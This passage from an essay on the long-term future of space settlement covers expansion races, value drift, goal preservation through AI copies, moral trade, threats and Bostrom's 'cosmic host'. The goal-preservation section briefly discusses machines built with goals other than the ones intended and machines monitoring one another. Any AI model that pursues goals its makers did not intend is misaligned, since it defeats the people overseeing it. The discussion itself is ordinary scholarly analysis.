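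The same 1,000-year delay would be disastrous in a race for a single solar system, where a lead of a few years can be decisive. Repeated delays are also much worse than a single one. In the example where settlers leave each colony after 100 years, a further 1,000-year pause at each star would lengthen every step from 120 years to 1,120, making expansion more than nine times slower. A civilisation can therefore settle its ethical questions before it leaves without losing much ground, as long as its settlers don't reopen them at every star.

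A civilisation can postpone creating happiness more easily than it can postpone preventing suffering. At Hanson's front almost all the probes fail, 999 out of 1,000 in the example. If a lost probe felt something like starvation, a fast expansion would cause suffering on a huge scale. But a probe is mostly machinery and needs little computing power compared with what a star could support later, and its makers might be able to build it without feelings. So this suffering could well be small beside the value of what follows, although no one knows what makes a machine conscious.

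### How much a small difference in speed matters

The finite reach of any expansion limits how far selection can go. In an endless, static universe, the faster of two civilisations would eventually surround the slower one, however slight its advantage. Suppose that they set out together from homes a distance D apart, and that the slower one loses a fraction p of its speed because of its goals. The places that it reaches first form a ball of radius

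R = D(1 − p) / p(2 − p).

For small values of p, this is close to D/2p. In the real universe, the event horizon is about 16.7 billion light years away, so if R is much larger than that, the faster civilisation runs out of reachable galaxies long before it can enclose the ball. The next table assumes that the faster civilisation travels at almost the speed of light.

| Distance between homes (light years) | Speed lost to other goals | Radius of the ball (light years) | Slower civilisation's share |
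|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One part in a trillion | 5 trillion | 50% |
| 10 | One part in a million | 5 million | Almost nothing |
| 10 | 1% | 500 | Almost nothing |
| 1 billion | 1% | 50 billion | 43% |
| 1 billion | 10% | 4.7 billion | 2% |

Carrying a spare instruction is harmless even when a rival starts nearby. A group could tolerate a precaution that slows every journey by 1 per cent if its nearest rival were a billion light years away, but it would lose nearly everything if the rival came from a neighbouring star. So selection should be much stronger among the settlers of one civilisation, who all start from about the same place, than between civilisations that arose in distant galaxies. A singleton or a firm agreement at home would remove most of the selection among those settlers.

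Between distant civilisations, a goal that slows expansion could still put a civilisation at a decisive disadvantage, as the last row shows. The speed of light limits this disadvantage. If a civilisation already travels at 99 per cent of the speed of light, no rival can be much more than 1 per cent faster. A probe at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light carries about 3.5 times as much kinetic energy as one at 99 per cent, for less than 1 per cent more speed. If the best practical speed is well below that of light, extreme civilisations have more room to pull ahead.

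The number of civilisations matters too. Suppose one in 1,000 has a goal that makes it spread unusually fast. If the reachable region has only five owners, as in one version of Kipping's model, the chance that at least one has such a goal is 0.5 per cent. With 5,000 owners, the chance is more than 99 per cent.

### Goals that consist of spreading

The plan to expand first and choose later works only if expanding quickly doesn't require using up the resources the civilisation would use afterwards. Hanson's title refers to the danger that settlers might take whole solar systems apart to launch a few probes slightly faster, and leave nothing behind for anyone.

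A civilisation that wanted happy beings and one that wanted paperclips would both regard burning resources to expand faster as waste, because each needs the matter for something. They could agree to slow down, which would leave both with more. Even without an agreement, each would have reason to stop burning resources once few empty places were left, so the last galaxies they reached should survive almost intact.

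A civilisation whose final goal was to spread and consume as fast as possible would not regard burning a galaxy as waste. Writers on the subject sometimes compare such civilisations to locusts. It would always dismantle a galaxy if doing so made its next probes 1 per cent faster, while a rival that wanted to use the galaxy would have to choose between preserving it and keeping pace. The fast-spreading civilisation would also have no reason to accept a treaty that slowed its expansion, because it doesn't want to slow down. The same would apply in an arms race to a civilisation that valued weapons for their own sake.

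Other differences could stop a civilisation from copying its rivals. It might refuse to lie or break promises. It might have fragile biological members to protect, or devote a lot of resources to keeping its descendants' goals the same as its own, while a rival does not care what its descendants want. A rival could even gain from a mistake, such as overlooking a drawback that it would have minded.

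Nobody knows how often "locusts", civilisations that want only to expand, would arise. Resources are useful for nearly every purpose, so evolution and competition could gradually turn the desire for them into a final goal. But a species usually needs other goals to develop technology, and a mind that wants only expansion is one of a vast number of possible minds. Locusts would also put more patient civilisations at a disadvantage only in places that the locusts could reach first or take by force. If prepared defenders can hold a galaxy with few resources, as Millidge argues, a more patient civilisation would keep whatever it had already settled.

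If locusts can't be bargained with, the surest protection is to prevent anyone from creating them, or to stop them while they are still small. Inside one civilisation, this would require close control over who may build what and who may leave, perhaps for as long as the civilisation exists. Such control could easily become oppressive or end all experiment and learning, and so might destroy much of what the civilisation wanted to protect. It also would not stop locusts already on their way from another galaxy.

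A cosmos full of locusts might still have some value by human standards. They would need intelligence to build spacecraft and solve new problems, and they would probably need to cooperate. If any mind that can model itself and its surroundings is conscious, they would be conscious too. Pleasure, beauty and kindness to the weak are less obviously useful for crossing space. If these slowed the settlers even slightly at every step, those at the front would be the least likely to have kept them.

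## Whether a civilisation can keep its own goals as it spreads

A civilisation could reach a million galaxies before any rival and still achieve none of its goals there. Its probes may carry an instruction to create happy beings once the race for territory is over, but this will work only if whoever is in charge by then follows it. Value drift is the usual name for unplanned changes in a civilisation's goals, over time or between its parts. Ord writes that after enough drift we might be tempted to say that one or more new civilisations had replaced the original.

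### Orders that take 100,000 years to arrive

A radio message takes up to about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. Settlers on the far side would wait about 200,000 years for an answer from their home world, so the home world couldn't supervise them.

Shorter distances cause much less trouble. Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls communication delays of minutes or hours within the Solar System rather trivial. He considers delays of years or decades between neighbouring stars comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people come to live much longer. He thinks isolation becomes serious only when messages take thousands or millions of years.

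Over such periods, even a small risk of drift adds up. If each settlement has a 1 per cent chance per 1,000 years of permanently giving up its original goals, 37 per cent of settlements will still have those goals after 100,000 years, but only about one in 23,000 will after a million years. For 37 per cent to keep them for a billion years, the chance would have to be one in a million per 1,000 years.

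Between galaxies, the expansion of space also limits how many messages can ever pass. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the distance to the event horizon, here 16.6 billion light years, as a budget. A ship that travels at a fraction v of the speed of light to a colony at distance R uses up R/v of the budget, because light could have gone that far in the same time. Each message between the colony and home then uses up another R. If the two are to exchange n messages, starting with one from the colony, the colony can be no further away than

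R = 16.6v / (1 + vn) billion light years.

The share of the civilisation's final territory within that distance is 1/(1 + vn)³, which gives the following results.

| Speed of expansion (fraction of light speed) | Share that can send one message home | Share that can also get a reply | Share that can exchange ten messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 58% | 12.5% |
| 0.26 | 50% | 28% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 12.5% | 0.5% |
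| 0.9 | 15% | 5% | 0.1% |

A fast civilisation still keeps in contact with more galaxies than a slow one. If it spreads at 0.9 of the speed of light, the region from which a message can reach home is about 140 times as large as at 0.1. But its whole territory is 729 times as large, so most of the extra galaxies are out of contact.

Colonies in nearby galaxies could exchange many messages. Olson calculates that a colony in NGC 300, which he gives as the nearest large galaxy outside our Local Group, could exchange about 2,770 messages with the Milky Way. A colony in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away, could exchange about 70.

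A home world could keep revising its instructions to a distant colony without ever learning whether anyone had followed them. By Olson's figures, if settlers travel at 0.9 of the speed of light to a galaxy 10 billion light years away, nothing they send from there will ever reach home, but messages that leave home during the first 8 billion years or so will still reach the galaxy.

The expansion could continue however much the settlers' goals changed. Olson points out that a machine concerned only with its home planet would have no reason to settle galaxies that could never send anything back, but each new colony might find its own reason to settle the next empty galaxy. A single planet might then found one huge domain whose inhabitants had no more in common than separate civilisations do.

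### Settlements that grow apart

In *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, the philosopher Torres (2018) concluded that colonising the universe could make humanity's annihilation more likely. Torres expects settlers to evolve into many different species, with their own minds, politics and religions, some so unlike one another that they could hardly communicate.

Torres then draws on the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people live in a state of war unless a common power, which he called Leviathan, keeps them in check. No power could police settlements that it can't reach in time, so Torres expects civilisations to be always fighting or fearing their neighbours. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney also warns that human settlements in space would grow apart, politically and eventually biologically, and that large-scale expansion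 would make catastrophic conflict more likely.

In a reply to Torres, Ćirković finds it hard to dispute that settling space leads to diversity, but he denies that diversity leads to war. He argues that aggression, defence of territory and favouritism towards relatives all come from natural selection, and that beings that have moved beyond biology would leave them behind. A society of minds running on computers would have no genes to pass on and no shortage of room, and it could easily copy itself and send the copies wherever it liked.

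He grants that different goals and ideologies could still cause conflict, but says that anyone who expects them to cause constant war has to show why. That is fair, but his account of life after biology is too hopeful. As Hanson's model of settlers shows, minds that copy themselves and vary are also subject to selection, which could bring back something like the drive for territory.

Ćirković makes much the same case for defenders in war as Millidge does, and adds that attackers would have little reason to rob anyone, because even if settlers had occupied 99 per cent of the galaxy's stars, billions would still be undefended.

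He also considers the weapons that Torres imagines could destroy whole galaxies. Pulling apart all the stars of the Milky Way would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, more than 3,000 stars like the Sun would release if all their mass turned into energy. It would also take tens or hundreds of millions of years, giving the enemy time to prepare.

A war to spread a creed is harder to rule out. Ćirković thinks that a movement would need far fewer resources to broadcast its message, or send it out as self-copying software, than to launch a crusade. If he is right, the same channels that are too slow for government could carry new ideologies between settlements. These ideologies could make distant settlements more alike, though not necessarily in the way the founders wanted.

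Ćirković's strongest objection is political. He argues that minds and cultures will also diversify on Earth, where enemies can reach one another far more easily. If diversity were dangerous enough that nobody should settle space, it would also be dangerous enough to justify suppressing it at home. He finds that conclusion repugnant, and blames the worst atrocities in history on attempts to impose uniformity. He also notes that if one species stays at home, it leaves the galaxy to the next species that expands into space.

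The comparison with Earth isn't exact, because people on one planet can talk, trade and share a government while they disagree, but settlers 50,000 light years apart can't. Still, he is right that preventing drift has a drawback, since a civilisation that wants the same goals everywhere has to stop its settlers from choosing others.

### What the lifetimes of empires suggest

Empires are the nearest thing in history to a government that tries to control distant settlements. In 2011 Samuel Arbesman, a complexity scientist, analysed the lifetimes of 41 ancient empires, from records that span more than three millennia. They lasted about 220 years on average, and the lifetimes fitted an exponential distribution, in which the chance of lasting at least t years is

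e^(−t/220).

Under a distribution of this kind, an empire that has lasted 500 years is as likely to collapse in the next century as a new one. According to the formula, about 10 per cent of empires last 500 years and 1 per cent last 1,000. The chance that one would last 100,000 years, the time a message takes to cross the galaxy, is about 1 in 10¹⁹⁷.

That last figure is not a serious forecast, but the absence of any effect of age is interesting, because if some empires were much sturdier than others, or if they learned from experience, old empires should have been safer than young ones. With only 41 cases, though, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

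The analogy may fail because Arbesman measured how long empires ruled, not how long their goals lasted. Christianity, for example, outlived the Western Roman Empire by many centuries, and a civilisation that cared only about its goals might not mind losing the power to command. Empires also fell for reasons that may not apply to settlements in space. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) lists four sources of past instability: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion. It argues that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could remove all four.

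Removing only one of them might achieve little. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

### Copying goals instead of teaching them

Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to keep a wide variety of goals unchanged for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They define artificial general intelligence as machines that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. A machine can copy its goals exactly, whereas human values change a little with each generation because parents and teachers pass them on imperfectly.

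Written rules aren't enough, because situations come up that their writers never considered. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a new technology, for example. But a civilisation could store a whole mind, either a detailed copy of a human brain or a machine that had spent years learning exactly what the founders wanted. Settlers could wake this mind whenever they had a difficult question, and then reset it.

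Stored data decays, so the settlers would need several copies. Suppose that each copy has a 1 per cent chance per year of getting a particular bit wrong (a bit is a single 0 or 1). Once a year the copies vote, and the majority version replaces the others. With three copies, the vote goes wrong only if at least two have the error, and the chance of that is

3p²(1 − p) + p³,

where p is the chance for a single copy. For p = 0.01, this is about 0.0003. The next table gives the results for larger numbers of copies.

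| Number of copies | Average time before the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years |
| 3 | 3,400 years |
| 5 | 100,000 years |
| 7 | 2.9 million years |
| 11 | 2.3 billion years |
| 21 | 30 million billion years |

Each extra pair of copies makes an error about 25 to 30 times less likely. A human brain may hold about 10¹⁵ bits. With 41 copies, the chance that even one of those bits goes wrong within a trillion years is about 1 in 4,500. Real computers make far fewer errors than this example assumes, and modern error-correcting codes need much less spare storage than simple voting.

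The calculation works only if the copies fail independently. If an asteroid large enough to destroy every copy at once hits every million years on average, the copies won't last much longer than that, however many there are. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest keeping copies in many places, first across the Earth and later across space.

Distant copies can't vote often, so errors build up between votes. If copies on opposite sides of the galaxy vote only once every 100,000 years, and each has a 60 per cent chance of going wrong in that time, a majority of three will be wrong 65 per cent of the time. Adding more copies would raise that figure. Voting therefore has to happen within each settlement, or between close neighbours, where the copies can correct one another before many have failed.

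Enforcement would have to be local too. Each settlement would have its own machines with the founders' goals, to run its industry and weapons and stop anyone from building a rival power. Machines that learned on the job might slowly change, so others that had learned less would monitor and test them. For an important decision, the settlement could start many fresh copies of the original mind, give each one the facts in a different order, and have them compare conclusions.

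Finnveden and colleagues would prefer one central authority to interpret a complicated goal, so that separate settlements didn't come to understand it slightly differently. The speed of light rules that out across a galaxy. They suggest that settlements could instead carry a procedure, set before departure, for resolving their differences if they met again.

The system wouldn't have to be perfect. If a billion settlements each had a one in a million chance of ever abandoning their goals, about 1,000 of them would do so. If those 1,000 couldn't conquer their neighbours, the founders would lose a millionth of their territory. An early failure would do more damage, because a settlement that changed while the galaxy was still mostly empty could pass its new goals on to millions of others.

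### Whether the copies would have the right goals

Voting preserves whatever goals the founders put into the machines, including mistaken ones. Suppose the founders want a galaxy of happy beings, but the machines they build aim for beings that smile. All 41 copies will agree, and the settlers will fill the galaxy with smiling creatures who may be miserable. The argument therefore depends on the founding machines having the goals their makers intended.

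Finnveden and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to ensure that a civilisation's machines keep its goals. They expect that the machines' makers could manage it with enough time and effort, because the machines would only need to be about as capable as people, and goals similar to the original ones might be good enough. An institution with no serious rivals could also test machines for as long as it liked and ban any it didn't trust. That advantage would disappear if several powers were competing to launch the first ships, because whichever tested least would leave first.

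Even machines that start with the right goals may not keep them. A machine has to learn about its surroundings, and learning can change its goals even if its memory stays intact. If the founders told it to protect "people", it would have to decide whether the word covers a species that its own settlers have designed. All the copies may reach the same bad answer for the same reason, and a vote among them would then not correct it.

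A cautious institution could forbid its machines to think about such questions, or even halt all progress in philosophy. That might preserve the goals, but the civilisation could not then discover that they were wrong. Finnveden and colleagues concede that if reflection does lead every careful thinker to similar values, only institutions that refused to reflect could keep any different values they started with.

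They are fairly confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could do so without changing at all. They also think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, as long as it doesn't meet aliens. They are judging what a determined civilisation could do, and don't claim that many would choose to do it.

One argument that a civilisation can keep its goals as it spreads assumes that an institution already dominates its world and can stop others from leaving without permission. That is plausible for one planet. Once several independent groups have launched their own ships, the same methods would preserve several sets of goals instead of one.

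### How an early lead could last

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, William MacAskill (2025) argues that whoever holds power at certain moments could influence the future for as long as civilisation lasts. This influence doesn't require anything to stay fixed. If two countries compete to lead the world, the winner's laws and leaders may keep changing for ever, but the future may still differ from the one the loser would have created.

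Some of his mechanisms give rulers more control over what comes after them. A ruler who never died could keep the same values in power indefinitely and fill the government and army with copies of himself. Rulers who could design the next generation wouldn't need much of a police force, because they could create citizens who liked the regime. People might also edit their own minds, for example to make their religious faith unshakeable.

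Other mechanisms remove the shocks that used to topple governments. At technological maturity, no new invention can upset the balance of power, and a world government has no foreign enemies. If star systems are easy to defend, as Millidge and Ćirković believe, whoever receives them first can keep them. MacAskill says a rule of finders keepers would favour the most powerful groups at the time of settlement, and an auction would favour the richest. He thinks minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output could send small craft to every star in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it.

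A ruler wouldn't need all of this from the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for ten years, then uses that time to secure it for another 20, and those 20 years to secure it for another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After 27 such stages, the government would have lasted for more than a billion years. The chance of completing all 27 is 76 per cent if each stage has a 99 per cent chance of success, and 6 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance.

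This is how a government could avoid collapsing as Arbesman's empires did. Their risk of collapse stayed the same however old they were, and any constant risk eventually leads to collapse. MacAskill's rulers survive only if their yearly risk keeps halving.

One objection is that nothing in history has lasted like this. MacAskill replies by comparing history to roulette, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in a slot. The comparison shows that past upheaval doesn't guarantee future upheaval, but we know the ball will settle because friction slows it. Whether anything would make a society settle in a similar way depends on the technologies he describes, and none of them exists yet in the form he needs.

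His historical example is also weak. The founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived in a recognisable form for about 250 years. By Arbesman's formula, about a third of ancient empires would have lasted as long.

MacAskill raises some of the difficulties himself. A dictator who controlled the whole world might change his mind or give up power. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone found a way round them. MacAskill isn't confident that the events he describes will happen, though he expects this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, about how good the future will be.

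Some of the difficulties matter less in space. A dictator who changes his mind can redirect only the settlements that his messages reach in time. If he has already sent machines with fixed goals to distant galaxies, his new orders may never reach them.

### After the galaxies separate

The expansion of the universe will eventually end all contact between groups of galaxies. Ord expects the distances between groups eventually to double about every 12 billion years. He calculates that in about 150 billion years light will no longer be able to travel from our Local Group to its nearest neighbour, though he cites other estimates of 100 billion and 175 billion years. Other groups will become isolated at around the same time.

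Ord calls the time before the separation the era of connection and the time after it the era of isolation. A civilisation still at home when the era of isolation began could reach only the Local Group, instead of the 20 billion galaxies within reach today. The cut-off comes sooner for slower ships, after about 80 billion years for those travelling at 2 per cent of the speed of light.

Most of the settling would be over long before then. A civilisation spreading at any constant speed would reach half of the galaxies it could ever reach within 30 billion years, 90 per cent within 60 billion, and 99 per cent within 100 billion. Neighbouring groups would still have time for hundreds of exchanges before they lost touch. Ord sees this as the time to keep the outposts' goals in harmony and to set them off in a good direction.

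After the separation, the groups can no longer send each other corrections. Old light from other groups would keep arriving for a while, growing fainter and more stretched. Ord notes that after about 2 trillion years even gamma rays from outside would have wavelengths longer than the region anyone could ever observe. The inhabitants of one group might then have no evidence, apart from their own records, that the others had ever existed.

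A common rule across the groups could then mean only that each had received the same goals before the separation and still kept them. Ord expects most of the lives and computing in the history of the universe to belong to this era, since the smallest stars burn for trillions of years. To shape that era everywhere, a civilisation would have to act during the relatively short time when its messages could still reach the other groups.

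Government could continue within a single group of galaxies after cosmic expansion separates it from the others. In our Local Group, the Milky Way and Andromeda will have merged by then, and the smaller galaxies around them will have joined them by about 450 billion years from now. An exchange of messages between the Milky Way and Andromeda would take 5 million years today but a small fraction of that after the merger, so the Local Group could become easier to govern as it became more isolated.

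Like the limits on travel, all these dates depend on dark energy staying constant. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) states the same condition for its limits on contact. If the universe's expansion stopped accelerating, the groups might never lose contact, and a civilisation would have to keep its distant parts in agreement for as long as they could interfere with one another.

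If the separation does come, it will end the chance of correction. But Ord points out that isolation would also contain disasters such as a war or a new ideology, which can spread from one place to others during the era of connection, and that it might let each outpost live more freely. If 1,000 isolated groups each have a 1 per cent chance of abandoning the founders' goals, about ten will do so, and the rest will neither suffer from it nor find out.

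## Government by agreement: trade, threats and common norms

Civilisations can't make rules together once their groups of galaxies have lost contact. Before then, civilisations with different goals may meet as neighbours, and neither may be able to conquer the other easily. They could live under common rules if each preferred the rules to what it would get without them. Their different goals might even make the rules easier to agree on.

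### Trading with someone who disagrees

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. He imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to the world's poor and thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that he will stop eating meat and she will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and believes the world is better for it.

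People with opposite views can trade too. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam, which both support. Two civilisations arming against each other could do something similar. If both cut their forces equally, neither would be in more danger, and both would have more to spend on their own goals.

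Forethought expects some reasons for trade to fade as technology advances. For example, investors trade partly because they disagree about the future, and better advice would reduce that disagreement. Other reasons would remain. One civilisation may want rocky planets in mild orbits, while another wants only energy. One may value its home region above all, while another doesn't care where its resources are. They may also differ in how long they are willing to wait, or in how they feel about the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

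Sometimes the same resources can serve both sides' goals. If one group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise. Groups whose values seem closer may have less to offer each other. Forethought's example is two people who both value worship but believe in different gods. Neither can worship both gods at once, so each might gain more from trading with someone who cares mostly about the environment.

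### War, an equal split and a bargain

Suppose two equally strong civilisations meet, with 100 empty galaxies between them. One wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible and scores one point for every galaxy it uses. The other wants a few galaxies full of flourishing lives. It scores 20 points for each of its first four galaxies and nothing for further galaxies. It also scores 20 points if no machine in the region suffers.

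The pi civilisation's usual machines suffer, though it doesn't care. It could build machines that don't suffer, but they would be 1 per cent slower. A war would destroy 20 galaxies and leave the other 80 to the winner, and each side would be equally likely to win.

| Outcome | Score of the pi civilisation | Score of the other civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| War (average result) | 40 | 50 |
| Equal split, with no promises | 50 | 80 |
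| Bargain: 96 galaxies to 4, and no machines that suffer | 95 | 100 |

The second civilisation gives up 46 galaxies it has no use for in exchange for a promise it values highly. The pi civilisation loses about one point by making that promise. Both sides do much better under this bargain than in an equal split, and war is the worst outcome for both.

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that human values resemble the second civilisation's. He thinks we would much rather be certain of one galaxy than have a 1 per cent chance of 100. The pi civilisation would be indifferent between the two.

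The gains shrink if both civilisations want as many galaxies as possible. If the second scored one point for every galaxy of happy beings, war would give each side 40 points on average and an equal split would give each 50. A bargain could beat the split only if a single galaxy could serve both goals. If a machine could calculate pi at 60 per cent of the normal rate and also house 60 per cent of the normal number of happy minds, sharing all 100 galaxies would give each side 60 points. At 40 per cent, dividing the galaxies would be better. Forethought thinks the best use of a galaxy is probably so specific to each goal that civilisations like these would gain little from compromise.

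Civilisations that always want more galaxies have the strongest reason to expand, so the ones that meet at distant frontiers may be those with the least to offer each other. This is a problem for government by agreement, because although they would still gain from avoiding a war, they might agree on little beyond where their border is.

Some things are hard to divide. Ord considers two people who would achieve more by working together on one project, though each would rather work alone than join the other's project. They can take turns if the choice comes up every week. If it comes up only once, they can toss a coin, or one can pay the other to join. Two civilisations could do the same with a project too large for either alone. If each would score 40 by itself, and the joint project would give one side 100 and the other nothing, tossing a fair coin would give each an expected score of 50.

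### How a lead tilts the bargain

Ord compares each possible deal with the default, which is what would happen without a trade. Neither side will freely accept a deal it considers worse than the default. Several deals may pass this test, and which one the two sides choose depends on how they negotiate. Poor negotiation could waste much of what they stood to gain.

A civilisation with a lead in weapons or industry can expect more from a war, so it can demand more in a deal. The mathematician John Nash proposed that two bargainers should choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over the default. If both civilisations want all 100 galaxies, this rule gives the first

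x = (100 + d₁ − d₂) / 2,

where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of galaxies that the two sides could expect to win in a war. If they are equally strong, both numbers are 40 and each side gets 50 galaxies. If the first has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the numbers are 72 and 8, and it gets 82. Its lead is worth 32 galaxies even though nobody has fired a shot.

A civilisation with limited goals is less exposed. If the pi civilisation had a 90 per cent chance of winning a war, Nash's rule would still give its neighbour all four galaxies and the promise about suffering, because the pi civilisation would give up much less by agreeing to this than it would lose by fighting. If the war would destroy nothing and the pi civilisation had a 99 per cent chance of winning, the same rule would leave its neighbour about half a galaxy and no promise. Limited goals therefore protect a weak civilisation only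 where conquest would use up a lot of resources, as Millidge expects it to between galaxies.

Two civilisations might find it easier to agree before they expand, though they are least likely to know of each other then. Forethought points out that people who aren't yet rich may get most of what they want from a modest share, because it meets their most urgent wants. Once they are very rich, they may care equally about every further galaxy, which makes them much harder to satisfy.

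The outcome also depends on how civilisations make decisions together. If ten civilisations decided by majority vote, six could ban something that only one valued, even if it did the others no harm. A market would let that civilisation buy permission.

### Keeping promises across space

Victoria has to know that Paul has really stopped eating meat. Ord calls this factual trust. She and Paul rely on asking each other once a year. Strangers could each set aside money that they would lose if they broke the deal, or they could check on each other now and then and end the deal if one had cheated. Checking works because a cheater who is caught loses the benefits of every later round.

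It would work less well for the pi civilisation and its neighbour. The neighbour would need to know whether machines perhaps hundreds of millions of light years away were suffering, and any report would be out of date when it arrived. Eventually, the expansion of space would stop reports from arriving.

Cheating would be more tempting if both sides could calculate which exchange would be the last, because neither would have a selfish reason to keep its promise in that exchange. Each would expect the other to cheat then, so neither would have much to lose by cheating one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every round before that. Ord's argument for repeated checks requires that nobody knows how many rounds remain, so uncertainty about dark energy might help to keep the peace.

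Forethought expects superintelligent machines to make unbreakable contracts possible. The two sides might design the machines for the disputed galaxies together and inspect them before launch. Keeping the deal would be one of the machines' own goals, so nobody would have to watch them. Each side would have to understand the machines well enough to be sure the other had hidden nothing in them.

Victoria also needs what Ord calls counterfactual trust, because the deal gains her nothing if Paul was going to give up meat anyway. Contracts can't help much with this, since even Paul may not know what he would have done. He might also start eating meat just so that someone will pay him to stop. Likewise, a civilisation could build suffering machines it had no other use for, then ask its neighbours for galaxies in return for switching them off.

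Ord doubts that this kind of cheating would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they thought the offers did more harm than good. He also warns that only those who make a trade are sure to consider it an improvement. Two civilisations could both gain by agreeing to divide the galaxies of a weaker third one.

### How threats could destroy the gains

A civilisation that creates suffering so that others will give it resources to stop is making a threat. In Forethought's example, Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. He may give in and lose the resources, or refuse and see the animals suffer. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whereas both sides of an honest trade are glad to have met.

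Threats could do enormous damage even if they were rarely carried out. Suppose a civilisation values each galaxy of happy beings at 1 and each galaxy of tortured beings at −100. If others carried out their threats in one galaxy in 100, the suffering there would outweigh the happiness in the other 99. Forethought concludes that, on many moral views, threats could destroy most of the future's value. The damage would be less serious for a civilisation that thought happiness and suffering equally important, unless suffering took far fewer resources to produce.

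Threats also favour some goals over others. The pi civilisation is hard to threaten, since the worst anyone can do is stop it calculating. A civilisation that cares about suffering everywhere is easier to threaten, because others can cause suffering outside its territory. It may also refuse to make such threats itself, so it could keep giving up galaxies to less scrupulous neighbours even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

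One defence against threats is never to give in to them. If everyone knows that a civilisation will always refuse, nobody gains by threatening it. But a rival could commit itself just as firmly to carrying out its threats. If each made its commitment before hearing of the other's, neither would back down. This is more likely when messages take millions of years to arrive.

Tobias Baumann proposed another defence in 2018, which he called surrogate goals. A civilisation would give itself an additional goal, such as preventing the existence of a certain harmless object, and care about it as much as it cares about the things others might threaten. Blackmailers would then threaten to make the object, and if they carried out the threat, nobody would suffer. The defence would work only if blackmailers believed the new goal was real, and even then the civilisation could lose resources by giving in.

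Civilisations could also ban threats and punish anyone who made them. Forethought isn't sure that everyone would accept such a law or that it would last. A civilisation that gains from threats has a reason to oppose it. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a threat. "Share this galaxy or we will both lose it in a war" could be a warning about what would happen anyway or it could be extortion, depending on who would start the war.

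### Bostrom's cosmic host

A young civilisation might not have to negotiate rules, because older ones might already have some. Bostrom uses the term "cosmic host" for whatever entity or entities have "preferences and concordats" that "dominate at the largest scale". The scale he means is that of everything that exists, including other universes if there are any. The host might consist of civilisations that each run a galaxy, superintelligent machines, gods, or beings who run our world as a computer simulation. He thinks that there probably is a host, for several reasons:

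- We may live in a simulation, in which case at least one simulator exists.
- The universe may be infinite. If it is also much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many very advanced civilisations. Even a finite universe could be large enough to contain many.
- Other universes may exist. Some theories of cosmic inflation predict huge numbers of them, string theory seems to allow for them, and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics implies that reality has many branches.
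- Some religions teach that there are one or more powerful gods.
- Humanity may build superintelligent machines that become a host, or part of one, later on.

He adds that the self-indication assumption, which favours theories with more observers, would make a host more likely. He also notes that the many-worlds interpretation can raise the chance that we are simulated. Suppose that a quantum coin toss decides whether anyone ever builds simulations, and that the builder would create a million simulated people for every real one. In a single world, the chance that we are simulated is about a half. In many worlds both results occur, so simulated people certainly exist and greatly outnumber real people, even though they live in only half of the branches.

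These reasons don't all support a government. A simulator or a god could enforce rules here, but civilisations beyond the event horizon could not. An infinite universe could contain infinitely many civilisations that had never agreed on anything, in which case no set of preferences would dominate. Bostrom recognises this and describes a range of possible hosts, from those whose members fight one another to those whose members are completely united.

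He suggests several ways common norms could form. Advanced societies might come to share the same values. Members that meet could develop norms as people do, and members that never meet could each choose their actions by predicting what the others would choose. Even enemies might want the same norm, just as two countries at war might both want an arbiter strong enough to make them stop.

Humans could have selfish reasons to obey such norms, since we may one day come within the host's reach. Bostrom also gives moral reasons. The norms, or an idealised version of them, might be part of what morality is. If they aren't, we might still owe the host some respect, as a guest should follow the rules of a house. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone wants, older and wiser beings are more likely to know them than we are.

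Bostrom's model is the "good cosmic citizen", which cooperates widely, respects the interests of others and doesn't insist too hard on getting its own way. It tries to help members of the host make peace if they are in conflict. The norms might allow it to spend some of its resources as it likes. He argues that we should build superintelligent machines to be citizens of this kind. The host might care less about the exact goals of these machines than about whether they cooperate and whether a modest amount of resources would satisfy them.

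How the host weighs its members would determine whose goals the norms serve. Bostrom mentions one vote per civilisation, one vote per unit of energy, and extra votes for the powerful or for those who arrived earlier. If the first civilisation has a million galaxies and nine later ones have 1,000 each, the first gets a tenth of the votes when each civilisation has one, but more than 99 per cent when votes follow energy. Bostrom thinks that newcomers shouldn't insist on whichever system seems fairest to them, so a civilisation with an early lead could have that advantage written into the norms before anyone else arrived.

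### Doubts about the host

*What can we say about the cosmic host* argues that Bostrom's idea of a cosmic host depends on weak assumptions. Advanced aliens would have to be rational in a way we could recognise, want to influence distant places, and think enough alike to arrive at common norms. The paper also questions whether the idea can be tested.

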